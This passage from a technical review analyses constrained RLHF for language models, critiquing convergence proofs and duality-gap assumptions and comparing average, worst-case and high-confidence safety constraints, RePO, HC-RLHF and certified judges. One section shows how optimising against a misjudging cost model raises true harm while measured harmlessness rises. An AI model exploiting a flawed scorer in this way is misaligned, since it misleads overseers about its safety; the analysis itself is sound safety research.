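Li and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.4 that the last iterate of their optimistic method converges linearly. The theorem applies to policies in which the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. In a language model, changing a single weight alters the probabilities of many responses to many prompts. Li and colleagues therefore adapt the method to neural networks and extend the theorem in Corollary 3.10, but there they claim only that the last iterate comes within a certain distance of the solution.

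### The optimistic method for a network

The method keeps two sets of network weights, the actual ones $\hat\theta_t$ and predicted ones $\theta_t$, and likewise two sets of multipliers, $\hat\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_t$. Let $\bar h(\theta)$ be the list of average constraint rewards under the policy with weights $\theta$, and $F$ the Fisher information matrix at $\hat\theta_t$. With step sizes $\alpha_\pi=1/(\eta_\theta+\beta)$ and $\alpha_\lambda=1/\eta_\lambda$, each training step has four parts:

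1. Predict the policy: $\theta_t=\hat\theta_t+\alpha_\pi F^\dagger\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\hat\theta_t,\lambda_{t-1})$.
2. Predict the multipliers: $\lambda_t=\max\{0,\hat\lambda_t-\alpha_\lambda\bar h(\theta_{t-1})\}$.
3. Update the policy: $\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+\alpha_\pi F^\dagger\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\hat\theta_t,\lambda_t)$.
4. Update the multipliers: $\hat\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\hat\lambda_t-\alpha_\lambda\bar h(\theta_t)\}$.

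After each policy step, the method moves the weights back into a permitted set $\Theta$ if they have left it. It uses the pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$ because $F$ may not be invertible.

Both policy steps start from the same weights and differ only in the multipliers, so one batch of responses from the actual policy is enough for both gradients. The predicted policy only has to generate responses for the reward models to score. The method therefore needs less computation than the usual extragradient scheme, which also computes a policy gradient at the predicted point. The Fisher matrix is a much larger computational burden. For a network with 7 billion weights, it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

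The matrix $F$ comes from approximating a KL divergence. In the exact version of the method, each policy step maximises the Lagrangian minus $\eta_\theta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, this divergence is about $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, which leads to a natural gradient step. Li and colleagues prove that this step is exact if every response has its own parameter, and conclude that the two versions then produce the same policies. As printed, however, the multiplier step in the network version is twice as large as in the exact version, so the two agree only after doubling $\eta_\lambda$ in the network version.

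### What Corollary 3.10 claims

Let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on the average error in each update of the weights. For suitable step sizes, the corollary states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi_{\hat\theta_t})\big]+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\;\le\;K\rho^{\,t-1}+\frac{2}{1-\rho}\,G,$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1, $K$ depends on the starting point, and

$$G=\Big(g_{\max}+(\eta_\theta+\beta)\log\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2C\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}}+(\eta_\theta+\beta)\Big(1+\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big)\frac{C\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

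Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that any permitted policy gives to any response, $g_{\max}$ is the largest combined score, and $C$ measures how strongly the weights affect the log-probabilities. The first term of the bound vanishes as training goes on, while the second remains and sets the size of the neighbourhood around the solution. If the updates contain no error, $G$ is zero and, according to the corollary, training converges to the solution itself.

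The corollary takes $\rho$ from Theorem 3.4, so its rate holds only if that theorem does. It also has further premises, and several of them are doubtful for language models.

### Full support and the smallest probability

A network with a softmax output gives every token a positive probability, so every response of limited length also has a positive probability. The difficulty is that this probability can be very small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ responses of ten tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so $p_{\min}$ is at most about $10^{-45}$.

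The second term of $G$ contains roughly $\varepsilon/p_{\min}^2$, which is then at least $10^{90}\,\varepsilon$. Suppose $C=1$, $\beta=0.05$, there is one constraint and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. With the step sizes that Li and colleagues suggest, bringing the neighbourhood below 0.1 would require an update error of about $10^{-94}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic already causes relative rounding errors of up to about $10^{-7}$, so at this scale the bound gives no information about where training ends.

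Li and colleagues note that a developer who filters out some responses can apply the theory to the rest as if they were the full set. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position would leave about $10^{17}$ ten-token responses, and the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ would still be around $10^{34}$. This filter also keeps different tokens as the policy changes, but the corollary assumes a fixed set of responses.

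The bound is loose even for the two-response toy problem. Suppose every permitted policy gives each response a probability of at least 1%, and each update has an error of one millionth. With the suggested step sizes and the most favourable constants, the bound on the neighbourhood is about 20, while training that starts from the reference policy and a zero multiplier begins at a distance of 1. These errors would shift the end point by less than a thousandth if each update shrank existing errors by a few per cent.

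The two factors of $1/p_{\min}$ come from the proof, which twice replaces a ratio between two policies' probabilities with its worst possible value. One of these ratios compares the policy before and after a single update, and it is close to 1 if the steps are small. A sharper proof might therefore remove one factor, but the remaining factor would still be $10^{45}$ for ten-token responses.

### Convexity

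The corollary also requires a saddle point among the policies that the network can express. Li and colleagues derive one from Slater's condition, but that condition guarantees strong duality only if the set of policies is convex. The set of all policies is convex, but the set that a network can express generally isn't, because choosing between two of its policies by coin toss can give a policy that the network can't express.

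Li and colleagues assume that the set of permitted weights is convex. One of their lemmas states this assumption, but its proof uses a different property, convexity of the set of policies. The proof relies on a straight line from one policy to another, whereas a straight line between two choices of weights usually produces a curve of policies.

A version of the Wi-Fi example with a single parameter shows the consequences. The three possible responses are the break-in procedure (helpfulness 5, harmlessness 0), the rambling answer (1 and 2) and the refusal (0 and 4), and the average harmlessness must be at least 2. The network gives these responses, in that order, probabilities in the proportions $e^\theta:10:e^{-\theta}$, with $\theta$ between −10 and 10. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, and $\beta=0.05$.

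| $\theta$ | Break-in | Rambling | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | nearly 0% | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 99.95% | 0.05% | nearly 0% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The best permitted policy has $\theta=0$ and an objective value of 1.25. The lowest value of the network's dual function is 2.38, at a multiplier of 1.25, so the duality gap is 1.13. At this multiplier, the Lagrangian is largest when the network nearly always refuses or nearly always gives the break-in procedure. A policy that chose between these two behaviours with equal probability would satisfy the constraint with an objective value of 2.41, but this network can't represent it.

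The example meets every stated premise of the corollary. The permitted weights form a closed interval, the refusal leaves a margin of 2, all probabilities are positive, and the updates can be exact. The corollary implies convergence to a saddle point, but no saddle point exists. The Lagrangian has a local minimum at the best permitted policy, so small natural gradient steps move the policy away from it. No other pair of policy and multiplier is a fixed point of both updates.

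Li and colleagues' toy problem can't show this failure, because its one parameter can produce every probability between 0 and 1. A large language model is far more flexible than the network in the Wi-Fi example, so its duality gap may be much smaller. But the size of the gap depends on the network, and Slater's condition doesn't determine it.

### Sensitivity and update errors

The constant $C$ comes from assuming that the log-probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, which means that a change in the weights alters them by at most $C$ times the size of the change. Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, so the effect of one weight can grow without limit as another weight grows. $C$ is therefore generally finite only if the weights are bounded. $C$ also tends to grow with the length of the response, because the log-probability of a response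 is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The corollary measures the size of a change by adding up the changes in all the weights. If each of 7 billion weights is wrong by a billionth, the total error is 7. Li and colleagues point out that larger batches reduce sampling error, but a total over billions of weights is hard to make small.

The paper's definition of the update error compares the actual update with a natural gradient step computed from exact averages, but the proof needs the distance from the actual update to the best policy that the network can express for that update's objective. The proof treats these two targets as the same, which is correct when each response has its own parameter, but not for networks in general.

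Suppose a policy with one parameter $\theta$ chooses between two responses to each of two equally likely prompts. The log-odds of the first response are $\theta$ for one prompt and $2\theta$ for the other, and only the first response to the first prompt earns a reward of 1. Starting from $\theta=0$ with $\eta_\theta=1$ and no KL penalty towards the reference policy, an exact natural gradient step gives $\theta=0.200$, while maximising the objective exactly gives $\theta=0.205$. The difference is small here, but increasing the batch size does not remove it.

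*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* avoids these problems by proving its guarantee only for unrestricted policies. It leaves the extension to neural networks for future work, because the constrained problem can lose its convexity when the policy is a network.

### Bounding the duality gap

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, do not assume that the network's duality gap is zero. Instead, they bound it by a number $\nu$ that describes how closely the network can imitate any conceivable policy. For every policy there must be a setting of the weights such that, for each prompt, two conditions hold:

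- the absolute differences between the probabilities of the two policies add up to at most $\nu$;
- the KL divergences of the two policies from the reference policy differ by at most $\nu$.

Let $M$ be the largest size of any reward or constraint reward, $P_p$ the best constrained value that the network can achieve, and $D_p$ the lowest value of its dual function. Their first theorem states that

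$$0\le D_p-P_p\le\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda_\nu\|_1\big)\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ is the list of optimal multipliers for unrestricted policies after every threshold has risen by $M\nu$. The theorem also requires a policy within the network's reach that exceeds every original threshold by more than $M\nu$.

The proof starts from the best unrestricted policy for the raised thresholds. The network can approximate this policy closely enough that each average score changes by at most $M\nu$. The approximation therefore still meets the original thresholds, and its objective is at most $(M+\beta)\nu$ lower. The remaining term, $M\nu\|\lambda_\nu\|_1$, accounts for the reduction in the objective from raising the thresholds, because the multipliers are the rates at which stricter thresholds reduce the objective.

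A second theorem shows that $D_p$ also lies close to the best value for unrestricted policies, again within a constant times $\nu$. But a good dual value doesn't guarantee a good policy, so two more theorems compare the network's policy with the ideal one. With the multipliers fixed at the unrestricted optimum $\lambda^*$, as in one-shot dualisation, and the network's Lagrangian maximised exactly, each average constraint reward differs from its ideal value by at most

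$$\sqrt{2L_D\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda^*\|_1\big)\,\nu}.$$

Here $L_D$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the dual function. The last two theorems also assume that the dual function curves upwards around its minimum.

Suppose $M=10$, $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is 1 and $\nu=0.01$. The difference in value is at most 0.2. If the safety score's variance among responses to the same prompt is at most 4, $L_D$ is 40, and the average safety score can differ from its ideal value by up to 4 points. Cutting $\nu$ to a quarter only halves this 4-point limit. The bound for repeated dualisation, which adjusts the multipliers to the network, is at least twice as large for the same multipliers. The theorems therefore don't explain why repeated dualisation came closer to the thresholds than one-shot dualisation in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

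The assumption that $\nu$ is small is very strong as written. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{1.1\times10^{11}}$ possible settings. There are about $3\times10^{13}$ prompts of three tokens, and a policy could assign either of two fixed responses to each one. The network has fewer settings than there are such policies, so for some policy, every setting gives the intended response at most half the time on at least one prompt. $\nu$ is therefore at least 1, where the largest possible difference between two probability distributions is 2.

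The proof of the first theorem requires much less, since the network only has to approximate one policy, the best one for the raised thresholds. Zhang and colleagues argue that large networks can approximate very general functions and that aligned models stay close to the reference policy. Both arguments are more convincing for one well-behaved policy than for every possible policy. But a developer can't easily measure how far the network is from the best policy, because calculating that policy's probabilities involves a sum over every possible response.

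In the Wi-Fi example, the network can't come closer than about 1 to the coin-toss policy. With $M=5$, the theorem requires a margin of at least 5, but the largest possible margin is 2, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is consistent with the large gap in that example.

These results concern policies that maximise the network's Lagrangian exactly, whereas Corollary 3.10 concerns the path of gradient updates, so they don't repair the corollary. A small duality gap means an approximate saddle point exists, but gradient updates may fail to reach it or stay near it. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only for the best iterate in a practical version of their method, with noisy gradients and incomplete policy training.

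### The optimistic method on a 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues tested optimistic updates on Alpaca-7B, with the helpfulness and cost models from the first round of *Safe RLHF*. The dataset contained about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts, and the only constraint was a limit of zero on the average cost. The experiment departs from the corollary in several ways:

| | Corollary 3.10 | Experiment |
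|---|---|---|
| Policy step | Natural gradient | PPO-style clipped gradient |
| Prediction | Policy and multipliers | Multiplier only |
| Multiplier step | On $\lambda$, stopping at zero | On $\log\lambda$ |
| Step sizes | Limited by the largest reward | Chosen to make the plain method unstable |

The modified multiplier step replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. This is easy to add to existing training code because it only requires storing the previous gradient, which is one number per constraint. If the violation is shrinking, the correction slows the multiplier's rise, which reduces the overshoot.

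Calculations for the two-response toy problem, with $\beta=0.05$ and both step sizes at 0.6, suggest that this correction can work without a prediction for the policy. With simultaneous updates, errors near the solution double every 31 steps under the plain method but halve every 53 steps with the correction. With alternating updates, they halve every 46 steps under the plain method and every 12 with the correction. The calculations apply only near the solution, and Li and colleagues don't prove a result for this partly optimistic method.

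The experiment used a multiplier step size of 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the later rounds of *Safe RLHF*. With the same update rule and an average cost 2 points above the limit, a step size of 0.5 would raise a multiplier of 1 to 2.7 in a single update, while 0.04 would raise it to 1.08.

The theory suggests much smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same cost model in their own experiments and found safety scores near 20 and below −20. For scores of that size, the step size that Li and colleagues suggest for their theorem is at most about 0.017. The experiment's step was about 30 times as large for a multiplier near 1, where steps on $\lambda$ and $\log\lambda$ have nearly the same effect.

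Li and colleagues report that the optimistic version ended with a policy that satisfied the constraint and earned competitive rewards, while the plain version ended with worse safety. On the test prompts, the same two models that had guided training scored the optimistic version higher on both helpfulness and safety. The correction gave a better final model at these step sizes, which supports the narrower claim that optimism can make training more tolerant of large steps.

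Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a tuned baseline, so a plain method with a smaller multiplier step might have done equally well. They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, and an unstable run can end at a good or bad moment by chance. They don't test several constraints, although the theory allows any number and their title refers to multiple objectives. A comparison with one-shot or repeated dualisation would show whether coupled updates are worth stabilising.

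### Do multipliers oscillate in large-model training?

The case for optimistic updates rests largely on the claim that plain primal-dual training oscillates in practice. Zhang and colleagues also write that it can fail to converge, and cite two papers by Moskovitz and co-authors. One, ReLOAD, concerns constrained MDPs, and the other reports results from training GPT-2, a small model. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for instability and sensitivity to settings, and deliberately used large steps in their own experiment. This evidence makes oscillation plausible but doesn't establish how often it occurs in large models at ordinary step sizes.

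Training curves alone can be misleading, because average costs also fluctuate from batch to batch. One test is to freeze the multiplier for a while. Swings caused by the interaction between policy and multiplier should then die out as the policy settles, whereas sampling noise would continue. Another test is to reduce the multiplier step to a quarter of its size. In the toy problem with alternating updates, this lengthens a full swing from about 23 steps to 46, while noise from small batches would have no regular period.

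The simplest fixes are to reduce the multiplier's step size and to measure costs on the newest policy instead of using a long running average. Both changes take almost no extra work, so they are the natural baselines for more elaborate methods. A developer can also evaluate several late checkpoints and release one that meets the constraint, but this requires extra evaluation and doesn't stabilise training.

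Another approach removes the separately updated multiplier. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat fine-tuning as a task with additional, application-specific requirements. According to Li and colleagues, the *L3Ms* method uses a relaxed logarithmic barrier. Unlike an ordinary barrier, a relaxed one stays finite when a policy violates a constraint, so training can start from such a policy.

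With a barrier, the weight on a constraint depends directly on the current margin, so it can't lag behind the policy as a multiplier can. However, the weight changes steeply near the limit. In the toy problem with a barrier strength of 0.01, natural gradient steps are stable near the best policy only if the policy step is below about 0.1, whereas the plain alternating method converged with a step of 0.6. A stronger barrier would permit larger steps, but it would also keep the policy further from the limit and give up more reward.

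## What a satisfied constraint says about safe behaviour

In the problem that Li and colleagues study, each constraint applies to a learned score, averaged over the training prompts and the model's responses. Even an exact solution guarantees only that these averages meet their limits, and developers usually want to claim more than this about the model they release.

| Claim | What has to be true |
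|---|---|
| Acceptable on average | The average constraint reward over all prompts and responses is at least zero |
| Acceptable on each prompt | For every prompt, the average over its responses is at least zero |
| Acceptable with high confidence | The model has passed a test that a violating model would rarely pass, for instance at most 10% of the time |
| Acceptable in truth | People who examined the responses would find them safe enough |

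If a model's constraint reward is +0.1 on 95% of prompts and −1.9 on the other 5%, its average is $0.95\times0.1-0.05\times1.9=0$. The model meets the constraint, but its responses to that 5% of prompts are far below the threshold. A small test sample couldn't distinguish this model from one whose average is slightly negative. People might also disagree with the scores.

### How an average hides bad responses

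Very harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average, so the amount of harm possible under a satisfied constraint depends on the highest score a response can get. If no constraint reward exceeds $M$ and the average is at least zero, the share of responses scoring $-t$ or lower is at most $M/(M+t)$. With $M=0.1$ and $t=1.9$, this limit is 5%, so the example is the worst case for its range of scores. With $M=1$, up to 34% of responses could score −1.9.

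Optimisation can create this pattern even if the reference policy doesn't show it. Suppose every prompt has a safe response with a harmlessness of 1 and an unsafe one with a harmlessness of −1. The reference policy gives each with equal probability, and $\beta=1$. On 95% of prompts, the two responses are equally helpful. The other 5% are requests for something dangerous, and for these the unsafe response is 6 points more helpful. With a threshold of zero, the correct multiplier is 0.05. The best policy gives the safe response 53% of the time on ordinary prompts and 0.3% of the time on dangerous ones.

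This happens because a single multiplier gives harmlessness the same weight on every prompt. The model meets the threshold with the least loss of helpfulness by being slightly safer on prompts where safety doesn't make it less helpful. A separate constraint on the dangerous prompts would need a multiplier of 3. Even then, half the responses to those prompts would be unsafe, because the constraint still averages over responses.

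A constraint for each of 27,000 training prompts would need 27,000 multipliers, and none of them would apply to a new prompt. A developer could instead set one constraint for each category of dangerous request. This fits the existing theory, since the constraint reward can be zero for all prompts outside the category. But the categories have to be reliable, and the developer has to know in advance which ones matter.

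### Penalising every unsafe response

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* starts by requiring every possible response to stay below the cost limit. That problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so the paper relaxes the requirement and applies the limit to the average cost instead.

Peng, Guo and colleagues try to stay closer to the strict requirement in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses that offset unsafe ones in the average. In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, so the average is acceptable although the second response is unsafe. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with its positive part:

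$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,C(x,y)\}\big],\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda_t+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max\{0,C(x,y)\}]\big\}.$$

A safe response now contributes zero, however low its cost, so it can't cancel an unsafe one. In practice, RePO divides each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe responses, and on helpfulness minus the weighted cost for the unsafe ones.

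The weight $\lambda$ can't fall, so it can't oscillate as a multiplier can. But the average of a non-negative quantity can't be below zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with a margin, and Slater's condition fails. A softmax network also gives every response a positive probability, so it can't satisfy the strict constraint if any possible response is unsafe. With exact averages, the weight would keep rising until it reached its cap, $\lambda_{\max}$, after which RePO would be a fixed-penalty method. The developer would then have to choose the cap instead of relying on the algorithm to find the weight.

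The stricter requirement can also greatly reduce helpfulness. In the toy problem of Li and colleagues, with $\beta=0.05$, the average constraint allows the forbidden response 30% of the time. With a rectified penalty of 2, the best policy gives it about once in 7,000 responses, and the average reward falls from 0.3 to almost zero. Many real prompts have a response that is both safe and rewarding, but this toy problem has none.

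Peng and colleagues first took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the constraint on average cost didn't make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared complete training runs, including stepwise alignment. The table shows the results. Lower cost is better.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
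|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, *Safe RLHF* | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, stepwise alignment | −8.3 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, *Safe RLHF* | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, stepwise alignment | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

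The *Safe RLHF* version of Llama3.2-3B has an average cost almost 7 points below the limit of zero, but the same cost model still classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduces this to 9% and leaves helpfulness slightly above its starting level. The Alpaca comparison is less controlled because it uses models trained and released by the developers of the two other methods, which may differ in more than the constraint.

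The last two columns measure different things. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap between 91% and 51% is not simply the cost model's error.

### Limits on the worst cases

A limit on the share of unacceptable responses is a middle option between constraining an average and constraining every response. In reinforcement learning, this needs no new theory. The developer scores each response 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and requires an average of at least 0.99. The constraint is still on an average, and policy gradient methods don't need to differentiate the score. However, all unacceptable responses then count equally, whether they contain an insult or instructions for a weapon.

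Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. In the example with scores of 0.1 and −1.9, the CVaR is −1.9 for the worst 5% and −0.9 for the worst 10%, so a threshold of zero on either would reject the model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the CVaR of the KL-penalised reward instead of its average. For a score $R$, a standard formula is

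$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\eta-R\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Only responses that score below $\eta$ affect the average on the right, and the best $\eta$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses from the rest. With $\alpha=0.05$, only about five responses in a batch of 100 fall below that score, so the estimates are noisy.

The coin-toss argument behind the theory also fails under a CVaR constraint. Suppose one policy scores 1 on 95% of responses and −1 on the rest, while another always scores 0. Under both, the worst 10% of responses average 0. If a coin toss decides which policy responds, 2.5% of responses score −1 and half score 0. The worst 10% then contains no 1s to offset the −1s, so its average is −0.25, and the mixture violates a constraint that both policies satisfy. For any fixed $\eta$, the constraint is an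 ordinary average again. A developer could solve the usual problem for several values of $\eta$ and keep the best result, but this takes several runs.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines how hard it is to control tail cost, the cost of the worst episodes, for simulated robots. Its evidence includes 38 training runs from four families of constrained methods on a navigation task full of hazards. Policies could meet the average cost budget while a small fraction of episodes far exceeded it. When training lowered the tail cost in the navigation tasks, the reward collapsed before that cost reached the budget. Safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare. Results differed on locomotion tasks, so the outcome depends on whether the policy can reliably produce behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. For a language model, the equivalent would be a safe and useful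 answer to the most dangerous prompts.

#### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the costs of the trained and reference policies across their whole range. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses doesn't exceed. If $Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, the trained policy is at least as safe in the best, typical and worst cases, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD, requires

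$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ can emphasise the most costly responses. RAD smooths this quantity so that it has a usable gradient, and adjusts a multiplier in the usual way.

The integral adds up improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. Suppose that every reference response costs 0 and $\kappa=10$. A policy with a cost of −11 on 95% of responses and 100 on the other 5% satisfies the constraint with equal weights, because the improvements add up to 10.45. Its average cost is only −5.45, so it would fail an ordinary average-cost limit of −10. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the equal-weight constraint, so this version is looser than the average constraint it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral alone does not certify dominance. Their risk guarantee requires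 the deteriorations to vanish, which they expect near the end of training.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a cost model classified 93% of responses from *Safe RLHF* as safe. For RAD, the figure was 92% with equal weights and 97% with all the weight on the highest-cost responses. The equal-weight figure varied by about 5 points between three runs, which is more than its difference from *Safe RLHF*. Although the version weighted towards high-cost responses produced a larger share of safe responses than *Safe RLHF*, it had a higher average cost and usually lost to it on helpfulness.

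#### Limiting how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study a developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a new task. The developer keeps a set of prompts with safe responses and measures how much less probable each response becomes under the fine-tuned model. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in log-probability for example $i$, the constraint allows $\Delta_i>\tau$ for at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples.

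They fine-tune by differentiating these log-probabilities directly, so they can't use a score that jumps from 0 to 1. Instead they require

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max\{0,\;1+b(\Delta_i-\tau)\}\le\alpha,$$

which guarantees the limit on the share of violations. With their settings of $\tau=0.1$, $b=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each term simplifies to $\max\{0,10\Delta_i\}$. The method therefore limits the average of the positive falls to 0.005, with the same rectified form as RePO. This is much stricter than allowing 5% of the examples to exceed 0.1, because even small falls use up the allowance.

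Each training step follows the ordinary gradient unless this would violate the constraint, in which case it makes the smallest correction needed. The correction's weight is like a multiplier, but a formula recomputes it from the current gradients at each step, so it doesn't carry over earlier errors. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

In the main tests, the number of harmful examples added was half the fine-tuning budget. The table shows the share of responses to 700 harmful prompts that an automatic classifier flagged when the new task was mathematics problems.

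| Model | Original | After safety training | Then plain fine-tuning | Then constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43% | 35% | 64% | 36% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 79% | 89% | 79% |

The constraint kept harm at the level of the safety-trained model for all three models. On Qwen-3.5-4B, this limited accuracy on the mathematics problems to 27%, compared with 63% for plain fine-tuning. But for two of the three models, the safety training had increased the share of flagged responses. A constraint defined relative to a reference model also preserves that model's faults. The classifier still flagged nearly four in five of Llama's responses as harmful.

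### Confidence from a finite test

Nobody can compute an average over every prompt and response, so a developer estimates it from a sample. A model can meet the threshold in the sample by luck, especially if training used the same prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* sets aside prompts for a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, works in two stages:

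1. Train the model with a constraint on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for sampling error.
2. Score the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper limit on the true average cost. Release the model only if this limit meets the threshold, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For $m$ independent costs with average $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper limit is

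$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of passing a model that violates the constraint. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta=0.1$, the added margin is only about 0.2. The calculation assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption but needs bounded costs, and for costs between −20 and 20 it raises the margin to about 0.7.

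Measuring the average score precisely doesn't reveal the bad prompts. If every score in the example with 95% and 5% of prompts rose by 0.03, the model would pass a test on 4,000 prompts almost every time, even though 5% of prompts would still score −1.87.

The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the small model Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta=0.1$, and it never released a model that violated the constraint. Even if the runs were independent, 30 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment gives no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

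On Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits tested, from 0 to −12, while *Safe RLHF* missed the limits of −9 and −12. These results support training with a margin, but a single run per limit is weak evidence.

A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will probably adjust the training and test again. With five violating candidates and a fresh test set for each, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 41% when $\delta=0.1$. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies configurations of a system for safer text generation, limits this risk by dividing the permitted error probability among all the configurations it tests. For five candidates, each test could use $\delta=0.02$, but would need a wider margin.

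*C-SafeGen* also bounds the risk of unsafe output directly. If none of 1,000 independent responses is unsafe, the binomial distribution gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the true rate of unsafe responses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million responses, none of them unsafe.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a prompt leads to a harmful response once in a million attempts, 10,000 samples will contain none 99% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation towards harmful answers to one fixed prompt, then uses the results to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer without steering. A positive lower bound proves that a weakness exists, but it applies only to that prompt and can't show that the model is safe.

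### When the score is wrong

All these methods use whatever score the developer supplies. The cost models in *Safe RLHF* correctly classified at most 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Their error rate of at least 4% is about the same as the share of RePO's responses on Alpaca-7B that the cost model still classified as unsafe, so a further drop in that share may not mean that the model is safer.

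Another problem with HC-RLHF is that it trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in *Safe RLHF*. Its statistical test may therefore establish precisely that the average cost is below an arbitrary number. Setting the limit relative to the reference policy's average cost would avoid this, as it does in one-shot dualisation.

Training can also make a small error much more common. Consider a prompt with three kinds of response, all equally helpful:

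- an unsafe response with a score of −1, which the reference policy gives 50% of the time;
- a safe response with a score of 1, which it gives 49% of the time;
- a harmful response that the scoring model misjudges and scores 2, which it gives 1% of the time.

The best policy multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda R/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Raising the threshold requires a larger multiplier, with these consequences:

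| Threshold for the average score | $\lambda/\beta$ | Share of responses that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% |
| 0.82 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.10 | 2 | 14% |
| 1.29 | 3 | 29% |
| 1.53 | 4 | 53% |

At first, a stricter threshold replaces clearly unsafe responses with safe ones. Beyond a certain point, it mainly increases the probability of the harmful response that the scoring model wrongly rates as harmless, so the model becomes more harmful. Its measured harmlessness keeps rising, so a test that uses the same scoring model would miss the increase in harm.

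Constraining a score has an advantage over maximising it because the multiplier stops rising once the policy meets the threshold. A moderate threshold can therefore stop training before the misjudged response becomes dominant. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for this purpose, but they needed a separate evaluation to find the right threshold.

The remedy is to have people, or a judge that played no part in training, check a random sample of the final model's responses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to certify such a judge with an upper bound on its error rate that holds with a chosen probability. If the judge flags 2% of responses and its certified error rate is at most 3%, at most 5% of the responses are unsafe. The certificate requires an independent, correctly labelled sample drawn from the same prompts and the same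 language model that the judge will monitor. Further training changes the model's responses, so the developer then needs a new labelled sample.

### New prompts, new training and longer tasks

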